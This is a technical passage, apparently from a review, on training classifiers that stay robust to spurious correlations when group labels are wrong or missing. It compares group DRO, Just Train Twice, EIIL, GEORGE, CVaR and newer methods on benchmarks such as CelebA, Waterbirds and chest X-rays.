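| Women, blond | 22,880 | 0 |

All the blond men are in group 2, along with 35 times as many women who aren't blond. Even if group 2 had all the weight, blond men would make up only 2.7% of the mixture, far from the 25% in the ideal reference distribution.

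This split is more promising for reweighting than the small example. With about 31% of the weight on group 1 and 69% on group 2, about 8% of the men and 8% of the women are blond, so gender no longer predicts hair colour. But group DRO isn't designed to find these weights, because it gives more weight to groups with high loss, whether or not that makes hair colour independent of gender. A model that called everyone in group 2 "not blond" would be right 97% of the time there, so the group's average loss can stay low while the model gets every blond man wrong.

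They also created bad groups for MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task, and for the tweets labelled for abuse. The table gives worst-group accuracy, always measured on the correct groups.

| Method | Groups used in training | CelebA | MultiNLI | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 40.1% | 70.8% | 34.3% |
| Resampling | Correct | 86.8% | 67.0% | 55.4% |
| Resampling | Mismatched | 44.2% | 67.3% | 26.1% |
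| Group DRO | Correct | 86.1% | 77.9% | 56.0% |
| Group DRO | Mismatched | 42.9% | 69.7% | 35.2% |
| Group-conditional DRO | Mismatched | 82.9% | 75.3% | 48.4% |

With mismatched groups, group DRO did about as badly as standard training on all three tasks. A variant that concentrates on the few groups with the highest losses reached 46.0% on CelebA with those groups.

The last row shows group-conditional DRO, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose. It multiplies each group's weight by a second weight for the individual example. Periodically, it gives the highest-loss examples in each group much more weight. Larger groups get a smaller share of this extra weight. By their formula, it goes to about 7% of group 2 in CelebA, or about 3,600 images, enough to include all 1,387 blond men. Average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 95.9% for standard training.

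That 82.9% is an optimistic estimate of what a developer without group labels could achieve, because model selection still used the correct validation groups. On the tweets, Zhou and colleagues also recomputed the example weights whenever accuracy on the worst validation group dropped, so the correct labels influenced training too. However, the other methods also used the correct groups for model selection, and they still performed poorly when the training groups were mismatched.

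Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, object that these groups look somewhat unrealistic. The criticism is fair for CelebA, since nobody would arrive at that split by accident. It is less convincing for the tweets, where the mismatched groups were four estimated dialects of English. A team worried about unfairness between dialects might well divide its data that way. The second version of group DRO fell from 56.8% to 36.2% when the groups were based on dialect alone instead of dialect combined with the label.

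Annotators had labelled 60% of the tweets in estimated African American English as abusive, but only 18% of those in the dialect group aligned with white speakers. Giving every tweet in a dialect more weight changes neither percentage, so dialect still predicts the abuse label just as well. The remedy fails even though the spurious feature is recorded, because the groups are defined by dialect alone rather than by dialect and label together.

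Zhou and colleagues also tried eight groups that a clustering algorithm formed from the tweets' text. Both versions of group DRO again scored within two points of standard training, while group-conditional DRO reached 45.1%.

### Chest drains and the gap between men and women

A team can have good reasons for choosing the wrong groups. For example, models that diagnose disease from chest X-rays often do better on one sex than the other. Two obvious explanations are that the training data contain too few women and that breast tissue obscures the lungs.

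In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested both explanations on two public collections, NIH and CheXpert. They trained models on data with 0%, 50% or 100% women and tested them on equal numbers of men and women. The proportion of women in the training data affected accuracy, strongly for some diseases. But in the NIH data, the models detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest) better in men even when every training image came from a woman.

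They then cropped the lower two-fifths of each image to remove the breasts, and the gap remained. In CheXpert, the gap for pneumothorax was reversed, which is hard to explain by anatomy. They concluded that something specific to each dataset was responsible, but couldn't identify it.

*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) found a likely answer by examining clusters of images on which the model did unusually well or badly. The standard treatment for pneumothorax is a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. The model was more confident of pneumothorax when the image showed a drain, whether or not the patient had the disease. A drain is a poor basis for diagnosis because a patient who has one is usually already being treated.

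In the NIH data, 49.5% of men with pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 42.8% of women. In CheXpert, the shares were almost equal for men and women with pneumothorax, but among patients without it, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. These numbers fit the reversal that Weng and colleagues saw, because a model that relies on drains would detect a larger share of pneumothorax cases in men than in women in NIH, and would raise more false alarms about men in CheXpert. NIH has no drain labels for patients without pneumothorax, so this explanation is incomplete.

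Olesen and colleagues tested the idea by making drains equally common among the men and women in a CheXpert test set. The performance gap between the sexes was highly significant before this change (p < 0.001) and not significant after it (p > 0.1). The drain labels covered only 972 CheXpert cases, so the test could have missed a smaller gap. The clusters also differed in which other diseases the patients had, and the researchers didn't investigate that further. Still, drains explain the evidence much better than breast tissue does.

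For atelectasis, another kind of lung collapse, they suspect heart monitor wires. Among patients without the disease, the wires appeared in 95% of the images they checked from the worst cluster and 10% of those from the best. They didn't repeat the balancing test for wires, so this explanation is only a hypothesis.

Rebalancing by sex could not have removed the model's reliance on drains. It changes the number of men and women in the training data, but 49.5% of the men with pneumothorax still have a drain. Even rebalancing sick men, healthy men, sick women and healthy women as separate groups would not change that percentage.

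### Testing many ways of drawing the groups

Alloula and colleagues reproduced this case in a controlled experiment. Each example has a label, a spurious feature representing the chest drain, and a visible attribute representing sex. The spurious feature matches the label for 95% of one visible subgroup and 80% of the other. In the test data, all eight combinations of the three variables are equally common, so the spurious feature does not predict the label.

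| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Visible attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Odd or even | Background colour | Digit colour |
| CheXpert | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Perceived gender | Smiling |
| Civil Comments | Toxic comment | Mention of gender | Mention of religion |

They trained 306 models with different groups and four remedies: group DRO, resampling, training a separate final classifier for each group, and CFair, which pushes the model to represent the groups in the same way.

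With standard training, accuracy was about 9 to 25 points lower on the balanced test data than on the validation data, which had the same correlation as the training data. Within the validation data, accuracy also differed by 3 to 12 points between the two visible subgroups. This gap was misleading, because a developer who saw it would naturally have tried to fix the problem by grouping on the visible attribute.

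That choice hurt performance in 10 of the 16 experiments, which each paired a dataset with a remedy. The paper reports no effect in another four, which leaves two unaccounted for. The next table shows accuracy on the worse of the two visible subgroups and the accuracy gap between them, for group DRO and resampling, averaged over the four datasets.

| Groups used by the remedy | Worse subgroup | Gap |
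|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Visible attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Spurious feature | 69.6% | 7.4 points |
| Spurious feature and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Spurious feature and label, half the group labels noisy | 74.1% | 5.6 points |
| All three variables | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

The gap between the visible subgroups narrowed most when groups were formed from the variable that caused it. Grouping by the visible attribute did no better than grouping at random. It lowered performance by only about one point on average here, well within the variation between runs, so group DRO and resampling with these groups are better described as useless than harmful. CFair, however, did serious damage, lowering the score on MNIST by 0.14 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

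Moderately inaccurate group labels did less damage than grouping by the wrong variable. Alloula and colleagues defined groups by the spurious feature and the class label together, then corrupted between 1% and 50% of the group labels. Group DRO and resampling got clearly worse only when more than about 10% of the labels were noisy, and even at 50% they beat standard training. The other two remedies were more sensitive to noise and often did worse than standard training. Splitting correct groups into smaller ones made no significant difference. Rough labels for the right variable may therefore be more useful than exact labels for the wrong one, at least when the remedy works by reweighting.

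### How close each grouping gets to balanced data

The differences between groupings follow from how close reweighting can bring the training data to the balanced test data. Alloula and colleagues measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. From the uniform distribution $u$ over the eight combinations to the training distribution $p$, it is

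$$D(u \,\|\, p) = \sum_{j=1}^{8} \frac{1}{8} \ln \frac{1/8}{p_j}$$

The two labels are symmetrical, so the eight combinations come in four pairs. Each row of this table gives the share of one combination from a pair, which would be 0.125 if all eight were equally common.

| Visible subgroup | Spurious feature matches label? | Before reweighting | After balancing by spurious feature and label |
|---|---|---|---|
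| 95% subgroup | Yes | 0.2375 | 0.1357 |
| 95% subgroup | No | 0.0125 | 0.0500 |
| 80% subgroup | Yes | 0.2000 | 0.1143 |
| 80% subgroup | No | 0.0500 | 0.2000 |

Before reweighting, the divergence is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(-0.6419 + 2.3026 - 0.4700 + 0.9163\right) = 0.527$$

The largest term, 2.3026, comes from the rarest combinations, which are ten times less common than they should be.

Grouping by the visible attribute leaves the divergence at 0.527. Each visible subgroup already makes up half the data, so weighting them equally changes nothing, and any other weights make the divergence larger. Grouping by the spurious feature alone has the same result, because its values are also equally common and each still predicts the label 87.5% of the time.

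Grouping by spurious feature and label together gives

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(-0.0822 + 0.0896 + 0.9163 - 0.4700\right) = 0.113$$

The spurious feature no longer predicts the label, but a smaller imbalance remains. The 80% subgroup now makes up 80% of the examples where the spurious feature doesn't match the label, but only 46% of those where it does. Grouping by all three variables removes this imbalance too and brings the divergence to zero. Two groups are enough to reach a divergence of 0.113, one with every example where the spurious feature matches the label and one with the rest.

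The paper writes the divergence as $D(p \,\|\, u)$, but its published values, 0.527 before reweighting and 0.113 after equal weighting by spurious feature and label, match $D(u \,\|\, p)$ with natural logarithms. The formula as printed would give 0.344 and 0.098. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, because the ranking of these groupings is the same in both directions.

Groupings with a lower divergence also performed better in the experiments, with absolute correlations between 0.73 and 0.97. But nearly all the groupings have a divergence close to either 0.527 or 0.113, so the correlations mostly reflect the difference between groupings that separate the spurious feature's successes from its failures and groupings that don't. A developer also couldn't calculate the divergence without knowing the spurious feature and how common each combination will be after deployment.

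Rebalancing may also make no difference if the pretrained model does not already represent the subgroup differently from the others. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) proposed this explanation in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, where they fine-tuned models on datasets of a fixed size while varying one subgroup's share from 0% to 100%. On chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether the fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none. On skin images from several sources, a model was almost 10% less accurate on one source if the fine-tuning data contained no images from that source. A team could check how the pretrained model represents a subgroup before paying for more data from it.

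### When the groups capture only part of the problem

Recording one real cause isn't always enough. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) added a strip of red or blue noise to pictures of digits, whose colour usually matched the label. Balancing the data by colour and label raised worst-group accuracy to 83.6%, from 38.0% with standard training.

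They then added a green cross whose position was also correlated with the label, and again balanced only by colour and label. This time, worst-group accuracy was 55.5% on test data where neither the colour nor the cross predicted the label. The model could still use the cross because the groups did not include it.

*Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, an evaluation of robustness methods on image datasets, found that the group labels in common benchmarks don't capture all the spurious correlations in the data. High worst-group accuracy on such a benchmark is therefore evidence of robustness only to the correlations its labels capture.

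The makeup of a group can also change between training and use. Jo and colleagues trained on CelebA with the correct four groups, but removed blond men with glasses from the training data and blond men without glasses from the test data. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the original data. The shift may not explain the whole drop, because they didn't test how well a model classifies blond men with glasses after seeing some in training.

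A similar change to Waterbirds had a much smaller effect. The rare training group of waterbirds on land contained only waterfowl, and the test group contained only seabirds. Group DRO scored 91.7%, compared with 94.1% on the original split after the labels of three misclassified species were corrected.

This remedy allows for some change inside each group. During training, it shifts each example's features in the direction that raises the loss most, by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. Rare groups therefore get larger shifts. The method raised worst-group accuracy on the altered CelebA data from 59.8% to 72.1%, but it needs a correct group label for every training image.

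## Can missing groups be inferred from a model's own errors or features?

A model's errors or features can replace missing group labels if the model relies almost entirely on the spurious feature. On the standard benchmarks, methods built on this idea recover much of the accuracy that real group labels would provide. But Lin and colleagues' proof implies that one can't tell from inputs and labels alone whether a new dataset meets this condition.

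### Upweighting a first model's mistakes

These methods first train a model in the standard way, often for a short time, and use its errors or internal features to divide the training set into stand-in groups. They then train a final model with those groups in place of the real ones.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, gave a very simple version. They train a standard model for a set number of epochs, meaning passes over the training data, and collect every training example it misclassifies in an error set $E$. The final model trains on all the data, but each error counts $\lambda$ times:

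$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda & \text{if example } i \text{ is in } E \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In Waterbirds, a model that relies on the background misclassifies waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so these images receive more weight. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO with true groups |
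|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, the method closed 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO, but only about half of it on MultiNLI. The CivilComments result is less impressive than it looks, because Liu and colleagues found that balancing the two labels alone does about as well as group DRO. They also used group-labelled validation data to choose the method's settings.

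### What the error set contains

The length of the first stage matters a great deal. Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples. The spurious feature agrees with the label in 9,500 of them (the majority) and disagrees in 500 (the minority). The final model's training counts each example that the first stage misclassified 20 times. These counts are invented.

| First-stage model | Majority errors | Minority errors | Minority share of error set | Minority share of weight in final training |
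|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertrained | 3,800 | 300 | 7% | 7% |
| Follows the spurious feature | 190 | 490 | 72% | 43% |
| Trained too long | 10 | 40 | 80% | 12% |
| Fits the training set completely | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 5% |

The undertrained model makes mistakes in every group, so its errors are little help in identifying the groups. Minority examples make up the largest share of errors for the model trained too long, but it has memorised most of the minority and leaves only 40 examples to upweight. A model that fits every training example leaves none to upweight, so the final stage is just standard training. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues got their best results when the first stage lasted 40 to 60 epochs.

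Garg and colleagues give a formula for the first two rows. If the spurious feature matches the label with probability $\rho$, and the model departs from the spurious feature with probability $\epsilon$, the minority's share of the error set is

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, this is 72%.

Real error sets are less pure. Liu and colleagues published how over-represented each group was, and multiplying those figures by the group sizes gives approximate shares:

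| Group | Share of training set | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 19% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 27% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 53% |
| Landbirds on land | 72.9% | 1% |
| Blond men | 0.9% | 9% |
| Blond women | 14.1% | 76% |
| Men, not blond | 41.1% | 13% |
| Women, not blond | 44.0% | under 1% |

Most of the errors were waterbirds on water in one dataset and blond women in the other. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because "waterbird" and "blond" are the rarer labels. When they removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead swapped every error for a random image from the same group, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. So the weight each group receives matters much more than which of its images receive it, and part of the method's gain probably comes from rebalancing the labels.

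### Other ways to form the groups

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks side by side. They push the first to become biased by changing its loss to

$$\frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

where $p$ is the probability it gives the right label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is $p^q$ times the usual one, so examples that the network already gets right count most. Early in training, these are mostly examples where the spurious feature works. The second network uses the ordinary loss, but weights each example by

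$$W = \frac{\ell_{\text{biased}}}{\ell_{\text{biased}} + \ell_{\text{second}}}$$

In an invented example, the biased network gives a waterbird on land a 5% chance of being a waterbird and the second network gives it 50%, so its weight is 0.81. A waterbird on water that gets 99% from the biased network and 90% from the second has a weight of 0.09.

Nam and colleagues tested this method on coloured digits, where each digit appeared in its usual colour in 99.5% of the training images. The method raised accuracy on balanced test data from 35.3% to 63.4%, while group DRO reached 59.7%. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, its worst-group accuracy was 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA, below Just Train Twice on both.

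EIIL, the method by Creager and colleagues that does well on CMNIST but fails on MCOLOR, searches for the groups. It holds a first-stage model $\tilde\Phi$ fixed and gives each example a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$. It then looks for the assignment that makes the IRM penalty as large as possible:

$$\max_{q} \; \big\lVert \nabla_{\bar w} \tilde R^e(\bar w \circ \tilde\Phi, q) \big\rVert, \qquad \tilde R^e(\tilde\Phi, q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(e)\, \ell(\tilde\Phi(x_i), y_i)$$

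The penalty is large when one environment contains the examples the model gets right and the other contains those it gets wrong, because the model is underconfident in the first and overconfident in the second. EIIL then trains the final model on the inferred environments with IRM or group DRO. On Waterbirds, EIIL with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups. For CivilComments, Creager and colleagues used a faster version of the search that separated the model's correct predictions from its mistakes, so EIIL used the same groups as Just Train Twice.

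*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces GEORGE, which infers groups from features instead of errors. GEORGE takes the output of the first-stage model's second-to-last layer, compresses it to fewer dimensions, and clusters the examples of each class separately. Group DRO then treats the clusters as groups. Sohoni and colleagues found that common clustering methods often missed small clusters, which tend to be the rare groups that matter most. GEORGE therefore splits the data more finely and then discards clusters that look spurious.

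GEORGE looks for hidden groups by clustering a model's features. Because the model's predictions depend only on these features, it would be equally accurate on two groups with the same distribution of features, so a gap in accuracy means that the distributions differ. But features can also differ between groups on which the model does equally well, so a cluster may reflect something harmless such as pose. Over four image datasets, GEORGE reduced the error rate on the worst hidden group by an average of 22%, compared with 51% for group DRO with true groups. GEORGE needs no group labels even for validation, because it selects models by accuracy on the worst cluster.

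### When the first-stage model relies on something else

All these methods need the spurious feature to dominate what the first-stage model has learned. For GEORGE, it must dominate the differences between features within a class, and for the others, it must explain the model's errors.

Inferring groups from a model's errors fails when the core feature is easier to learn than the spurious one. Nam and colleagues trained a standard network to recognise digits, each of which nearly always appeared in its own colour. The network was 50.3% accurate on balanced test data, compared with 96.4% after training on balanced data. When they trained it to name the colour instead, making the digit the spurious feature, accuracy was 99.97%, almost the same as with balanced training data. The correlation was just as strong, but the network did not need to use it, so its few errors would not help identify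 the groups.

Lin and colleagues showed that EIIL does real damage in this situation. Creager and colleagues saw the same failure on CMNIST when they lowered the share of wrong labels below 10%, which made shape a better predictor than colour. But when they replaced the first-stage model with a hand-coded one that used only colour, EIIL did well whatever the share of wrong labels. The failure therefore came from the first-stage model rather than the search. Just Train Twice is safer here because setting $\lambda = 1$ turns it back into standard training, but a developer needs some way to know that this setting is right.

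Mislabelled examples can also make up much of the error set. Nam and colleagues point to earlier evidence that networks fit randomly labelled examples late in training, as they do minority examples. In the invented dataset above, suppose that 500 of the majority examples have the wrong label and that the first-stage model misclassifies them all, in addition to its other errors. The minority's share of the error set drops from 72% to 42%, and the final model trains on each wrong label 20 times. A quarter of CMNIST's labels are wrong, but it doesn't test for this problem because its colours are correlated with the recorded labels, including the wrong ones. Mislabelled digits are therefore no more common among the colour model's errors than elsewhere.

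### Several spurious features at once

A dataset with two spurious features causes a different problem. Suppose the background matches the label in 90% of images and the object's colour matches it in 80%, independently for a given label. A model that uses both features will follow the background whenever they disagree. Splitting the data by whether the model's predictions are correct is then the same as splitting it by whether the background matches the label. The colour matches the label in 80% of each part, so it looks stable, and a method that searches for stable features will keep it.

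Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, turn this into a general criterion, which they call falsity exposure. Let $h(X_s)$ be anything computed from the spurious features. The groups $g$ meet the criterion if

$$P(Y \mid h(X_s), g) = P(Y \mid h(X_s), g') \;\text{ for all } g, g' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(Y \mid h(X_s)) = P(Y)$$

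Any spurious feature that predicts the label must predict it better in some groups than in others. Colour breaks this rule in the example because it predicts the label equally well in every group.

Their other criterion, label balance, requires the labels to occur in the same proportions in every group. EIIL can infer groups that are far from balanced. On MultiNLI, the ratio of one label to another was 2.87 in one inferred group and 0.17 in the other. The same evidence in a sentence pair then implies a different answer in each group, so even a core feature looks unstable.

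Chen and colleagues designed a method, SCILL, to meet both criteria. It splits examples into groups by the first-stage model's output until the output differs little between the labels within each group. It then reweights the examples so that every group has the same label proportions. On digits with two spurious features, a colour and a patch, the best possible accuracy is about 75%. A perfect majority–minority split reached 63.9%, while SCILL reached 70.2% with a first-stage model that used only the two spurious features. In both cases, Chen and colleagues chose the final model using data from the test distribution.

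Chen and colleagues' guarantee for SCILL requires a first-stage model that uses only spurious features and predicts the label as well as those features allow. The proof also assumes that core and spurious features are independent given the label. For MultiNLI, they approximated the required model by training one on hand-crafted features of sentence structure. SCILL then scored 69.1% on HANS, a test set built to defeat shortcuts based on word overlap, compared with 64.9% for standard training and 65.4% for EIIL. But someone had to know about the shortcut to craft those features.

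### Newer methods and the records they use

Later methods score much higher, but they differ in how much group information they use. The figures below are worst-group accuracies from separate papers, so small differences between them mean little.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Group labels used before testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% | Validation, to choose settings |
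| GIC | 86.3% | 89.4% | 72.5% | Validation, to decide when to stop |
| Evidential alignment | 92.2% | 84.4% | 80.2% | None |
| NCT | 88.0% | 86.1% | – | None |
| ProME | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% | Validation, to fit the last layer and select a model |

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, present GIC, which adds a second dataset where the groups occur in different proportions. It trains a classifier whose output $\hat a$ should predict the label in the training data, but have a different relation to the label in the comparison data:

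$$\min \; H(y, \hat a) - \gamma\, D\big(P_{\text{train}}(y \mid \hat a) \,\|\, P_{\text{comp}}(y \mid \hat a)\big)$$

$H$ is the usual classification loss, $D$ measures how far apart the two relations are, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. A core feature would have the same relation to the label in both datasets, so the $D$ term favours spurious features. GIC found more than 60% of the minority examples on every dataset tested, and over 80% on CelebA. With the same upweighting method on CelebA, GIC's groups gave 87.2%, EIIL's groups gave 84.8%, and groups inferred from a standard model's errors gave 81.5%.

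GIC uses a record of each example's environment, namely which dataset it came from, although Han and Zou describe the method as needing no additional information. They also suggest creating the comparison data by resampling the training set according to a standard model's errors. This removes the need for a second dataset but again assumes that those errors identify minority examples.

Garg and colleagues' method, NCT, gives each inferred group its own output in the network. After a first round of training, it splits each class into an "easy" branch for correct predictions and a "hard" branch for errors, then continues training with the branches as labels. A new image receives the class of the highest-scoring branch. The hard branches captured 82% of landbirds on water and 73% of blond men, but the easy blond branch captured only 74% of blond women. There are 16 times as many blond women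 as blond men, so if most of the remaining women went to the hard branch, they would outnumber the men there by more than five to one.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, use the model's uncertainty as well as its errors. The model outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \geq 0$ for each of $K$ classes, and its uncertainty is

$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_{k} (e_k + 1)}$$

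They then refit the last layer on half of the validation set, weighting correct predictions by 1 and errors by $u$. They describe this as upweighting the errors, but $u$ can't exceed 1, so the formula as printed never gives an error more weight than a correct prediction. The formula would discount confident errors most, which is sensible for a mislabelled image but not for a blond man whom the model confidently classifies as "not blond".

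The data used for refitting may explain part of the method's success. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the Waterbirds validation set so that the background is not correlated with the type of bird. Refitting on those images needs no group labels, but it benefits from the labels they used to balance the set. A developer whose validation data have the same correlation as the training data wouldn't have this advantage.

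*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages the features of each class into a prototype. It then measures how much closer each example is to its own class's prototype than to the other class's, splits the data at the median, and trains for stability across the two halves. This split is coarse because only 5% of the Waterbirds training images have a mismatched background. Even if a perfect ranking put all of them in the lower half, they would make up just 10% of it.

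ProME's high score on Waterbirds is better evidence for refitting with group labels than for inferring groups, because the inferred environments contributed little to it. Wang and colleagues compared four versions of the first stage, whose worst-group accuracies differed by up to 12.2 points. After they refitted the last layer on group-labelled validation data, the largest difference was 1.25 points. A version with no stability penalty, which therefore did not use the environments, scored 90.7%, and the version with one scored 90.3%.

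Rankings that combine results from different papers are also fragile. For Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer method on CivilComments, Wang and colleagues list 70.1% and Ye and colleagues list 81.8%. ProME's 78.7% is therefore either 8.6 points above that method or 3.1 points below it, depending on which figure is used.

### Results outside the standard benchmarks

The gains are much less consistent on other data. Garg and colleagues tested several methods on ISIC, a collection of skin images where coloured patches appear mostly beside benign lesions. They scored each method on lesions without a patch, using the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

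| Method | Score without patches |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.922 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.862 |
| GEORGE | 0.912 |
| EIIL | 0.921 |
| NCT | 0.924 |
| Group DRO with true groups | 0.923 |

Just Train Twice clearly hurt performance, and no method beat standard training by more than 0.002. Using the true groups didn't help either, so the patches may not have hurt the standard model much. The choice of measure could also matter. This one depends on how well the model ranks malignant lesions above benign ones, so predicting the rarer label more often doesn't by itself improve the score, though it can raise worst-group accuracy.

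On a digit task in which the digit 8 was rare, standard training already scored 93.9% on the worst group. Just Train Twice and NCT, which use the model's errors, scored 92.2% and 93.7%, while GEORGE, which clusters the model's features, scored 95.7%. Clustering may suit this task better because an 8 looks different from other digits whether or not the model gets it wrong.

Ye and colleagues tested their method on chest X-rays from CheXpert, with groups defined by race, sex and whether the X-ray had any finding. Worst-group accuracy rose from 22.0% with standard training to 73.6%, while average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.9%. Just Train Twice reached 60.4% on the worst group. This is the most encouraging result outside the usual benchmarks because it comes from real medical images. But Ye and colleagues also sampled the two diagnostic labels equally when they refitted the model, and a shift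 towards the rarer label could produce the same pattern. A comparison with label balancing alone on these X-rays would show how much the inferred information added.

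## How can a model be tested or chosen when no data record the groups?

Without group records, a developer can still calculate an upper limit on the error in any group of a given size, but for small groups this limit is usually 100%. Choosing between models is easier than testing them. Some scores need only inputs and labels, and developers who use them often choose a model nearly as good as they would with group labels. But these scores rely on assumptions that inputs and labels can't confirm.

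### What average error guarantees

Suppose a model has an error rate of $e$ on all the data and $e_g$ on a group that makes up a share $a$ of the data. The group can't contain more errors than the whole dataset does, so

$$a\,e_g \leq e, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad e_g \leq \min\left(1, \frac{e}{a}\right)$$

If the model has 5% error overall, it could be wrong on up to 25% of a group that makes up 20% of the data, and on every member of a group that makes up 5%. The table gives the lowest accuracy a group could have.

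| Average accuracy | Group is 20% of the data | Group is 5% | Group is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 80% | 0% |
| 95% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Nobody can tighten this limit without more information, because the errors could be concentrated in the group. Blond men are 0.85% of the CelebA training images. To guarantee even 50% accuracy on a group of that size, the average error would have to be at most 0.43%. The standard model that Zhou and colleagues trained had an average error of 4.1%, almost ten times as high.

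### The worst fraction of examples

The same reasoning works for any loss. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the fraction $a$ of examples with the highest losses:

$$\text{CVaR}_a = \min_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{a}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell - \eta,\, 0)\big] \right\}$$

The best $\eta$ is the loss value that separates the worst fraction $a$ of the examples from the rest. The CVaR is the average loss over that worst fraction, so no group with share $a$ or larger can have a higher average loss. A developer who knows only the size of the smallest group could therefore limit the loss in every group by training the model to have a low CVaR.

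CVaR does not help choose between ordinary classifiers by their errors. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that when every prediction is either right or wrong, CVaR equals $\min(1, e/a)$, where $e$ is the average error and CVaR averages the loss over the worst fraction $a$ of examples. It therefore ranks models as average error does, except that it ties all models with an error above $a$.

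A model that is 90% accurate could be wrong on every example in a group that makes up 10% of the data. One proposal for reducing this risk is to choose at random among several models for each prediction. In its example, five models are each 90% accurate and no two misclassify the same example. Half the examples then have a 20% chance of a wrong prediction and the rest have none, so the group's expected error is at most 20%. This example is very favourable, since a majority vote of the five models would never be wrong. Models that have learned the same spurious feature would tend to fail on the same examples, and choosing among them at random would then help little.

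Training usually minimises a continuous loss, for which CVaR and the average can rank models differently. But the examples with the highest loss aren't necessarily from a neglected group. If 2% of the labels are wrong and the rare group makes up 1% of the data, mislabelled examples could account for all of the worst 1%.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, saw this problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. CVaR training gave lower average and worst-group accuracy than standard training, and its accuracy jumped up and down during training. They then removed the 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples that were hardest for a standard model, and CVaR training became stable and did well. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, standard training did only slightly worse, but CVaR training became much worse again.

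One remedy ignores a small fraction of the highest-loss examples at each step and applies CVaR to the rest. It improved accuracy and stability, but the examples it ignores may include the rare group. On CelebA, ignoring 1% of the images could remove every image of a blond man.

Yang and colleagues also found little benefit from CVaR training in their benchmark. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 57.8% over twelve datasets, compared with 59.9% for standard training. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 18 points lower with CVaR than with standard training.

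*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) makes the limit less pessimistic by considering only groups defined by recorded attributes $Z$, such as age and race. It replaces each example's loss with the average loss among examples that have the same attributes, $\mu(Z) = \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid Z]$, and takes the CVaR of these averages. If a model is wrong about 10% of people at every age, the error rate is 100% among the worst tenth of individual predictions but only 10% among the worst tenth of people chosen by age.

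Few people may share exactly the same attributes, so Li and colleagues fit a second model that predicts the loss from $Z$, and correct for its mistakes on separate data. The developer has to choose the group size. For a model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they suggest 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. Another option is to fix the highest acceptable loss $\bar\ell$ and report the smallest group size that satisfies it:

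$$\alpha^* = \inf\{\alpha : \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\mu(Z)) \leq \bar\ell\,\}$$

The method covers combinations of attributes that nobody thought to check, but not causes unrelated to those attributes. If $Z$ contains only age and sex, the average for each combination of age and sex includes X-rays with and without chest drains, so it can hide a failure on patients without drains.

### Group labels in model selection

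Many methods described as needing no group labels still use them to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Tsirigotis and colleagues compiled published results that suggest how much this matters, even for standard training.

| How the standard model was selected | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With group labels | 86.7% | 97.6% | 77.8% | 93.1% |
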